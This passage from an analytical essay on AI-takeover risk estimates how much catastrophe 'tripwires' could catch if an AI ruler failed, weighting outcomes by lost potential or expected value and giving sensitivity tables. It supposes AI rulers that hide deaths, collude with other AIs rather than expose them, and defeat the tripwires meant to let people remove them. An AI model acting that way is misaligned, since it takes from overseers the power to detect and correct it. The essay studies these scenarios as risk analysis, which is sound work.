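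Tripwires avoid part of Rost's problem, because people can see that a silo is empty without following a ruler's reasoning. But they all depend on the fourth condition. Whether people act because of deaths, arrests or a broken promise, they have to take control from the same ruler, probably by the same means. If their chance of doing so halves, the share of the risk that the tripwires cover halves too, however many tripwires there are.

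A possible remedy is to have several AIs with different goals watch one another. Rost examined only one ruling AI, but thinks that several might provide some of the missing checks. One AI could report deaths that another had hidden. People would still have to decide which AI to believe, and without help they could do so only when the AIs disagreed about something people could see. The AIs might also gain more by cooperating than by exposing each other.

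### Weighting failures by the value they lose

The sum above treats every existential catastrophe as equally bad and leaves out futures that are pleasant but much worse than they could have been. Weighting outcomes by the value lost can change the result greatly. MacAskill says his illustrative figures, an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, are close to his own views.

It also matters what people compare the loss with. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by the potential it destroys or by the expected value it destroys. If the best future is worth 100 points, extinction destroys 100 points of potential. But if people were heading for a future worth only 10 points, it destroys just 10 points of expected value. Using MacAskill's figures, the catastrophes' share of the total loss is

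by potential: (20% × 100) ÷ (20% × 100 + 80% × 90) ≈ 22%

by expected value: (20% × 10) ÷ (20% × 10 + 80% × 90) ≈ 2.7%

If tripwires catch 12.5% of the catastrophes and none of the disappointing futures, coverage falls to about 2.7% by the first measure and 0.3% by the second. These figures assume that an AI ruler would cause all the catastrophes and disappointing futures. They may also include some failures twice, because Clarke and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe included cases where humanity survives but falls drastically and permanently short of its potential.

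Small changes in MacAskill's figures greatly widen the 36-fold gap between the gain from achieving the best future and the gain from making survival certain:

| Chance of survival | Value of the future if people survive | Gain from the best future ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

The two gains are equal when the first two columns are equal, for example at 10% each. If the chance of survival is the lower of the two, preventing catastrophes matters more. With a 20% chance of survival and a future worth 50% of the best, the ratio is 0.25, and coverage by expected value rises to 10%. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* accepts that MacAskill's argument does not work for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely.

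MacAskill also expects a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe to have a worse future than average, since it was probably already badly coordinated. That would make a successful tripwire less valuable. But people who had just recognised a failed AI ruler and removed it would have shown that they could coordinate rather well.

### Which assumptions change the answer most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how little the starting estimate can be trusted:

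| Assumption (illustrative) | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 12.5% |
| 70% of the risk comes from a single hostile AI, and 10% from each other scenario | 7.5% |
| 70% comes from "other scenarios", and 10% from each named one | 16.5% |
| Half of failed rulers defeat every tripwire that would otherwise have worked | 6.3% |
| Each condition holds nine times in ten for every scenario | 66% |
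| Disappointing futures count, by lost potential | 2.7% |
| Disappointing futures count, by lost expected value | 0.3% |

The experts' disagreement about scenarios matters least, partly because the illustrative chances are low for all of them. The reliability of the four conditions matters much more, and people could improve it, for example by keeping the skills to run essential services. The dispute over uncreated value matters most, and better forecasts would not resolve it. Two people could agree about everything an AI ruler was likely to do and still put coverage at 12.5% and 0.3%, because only one of them counts it as a loss when good lives never begin.
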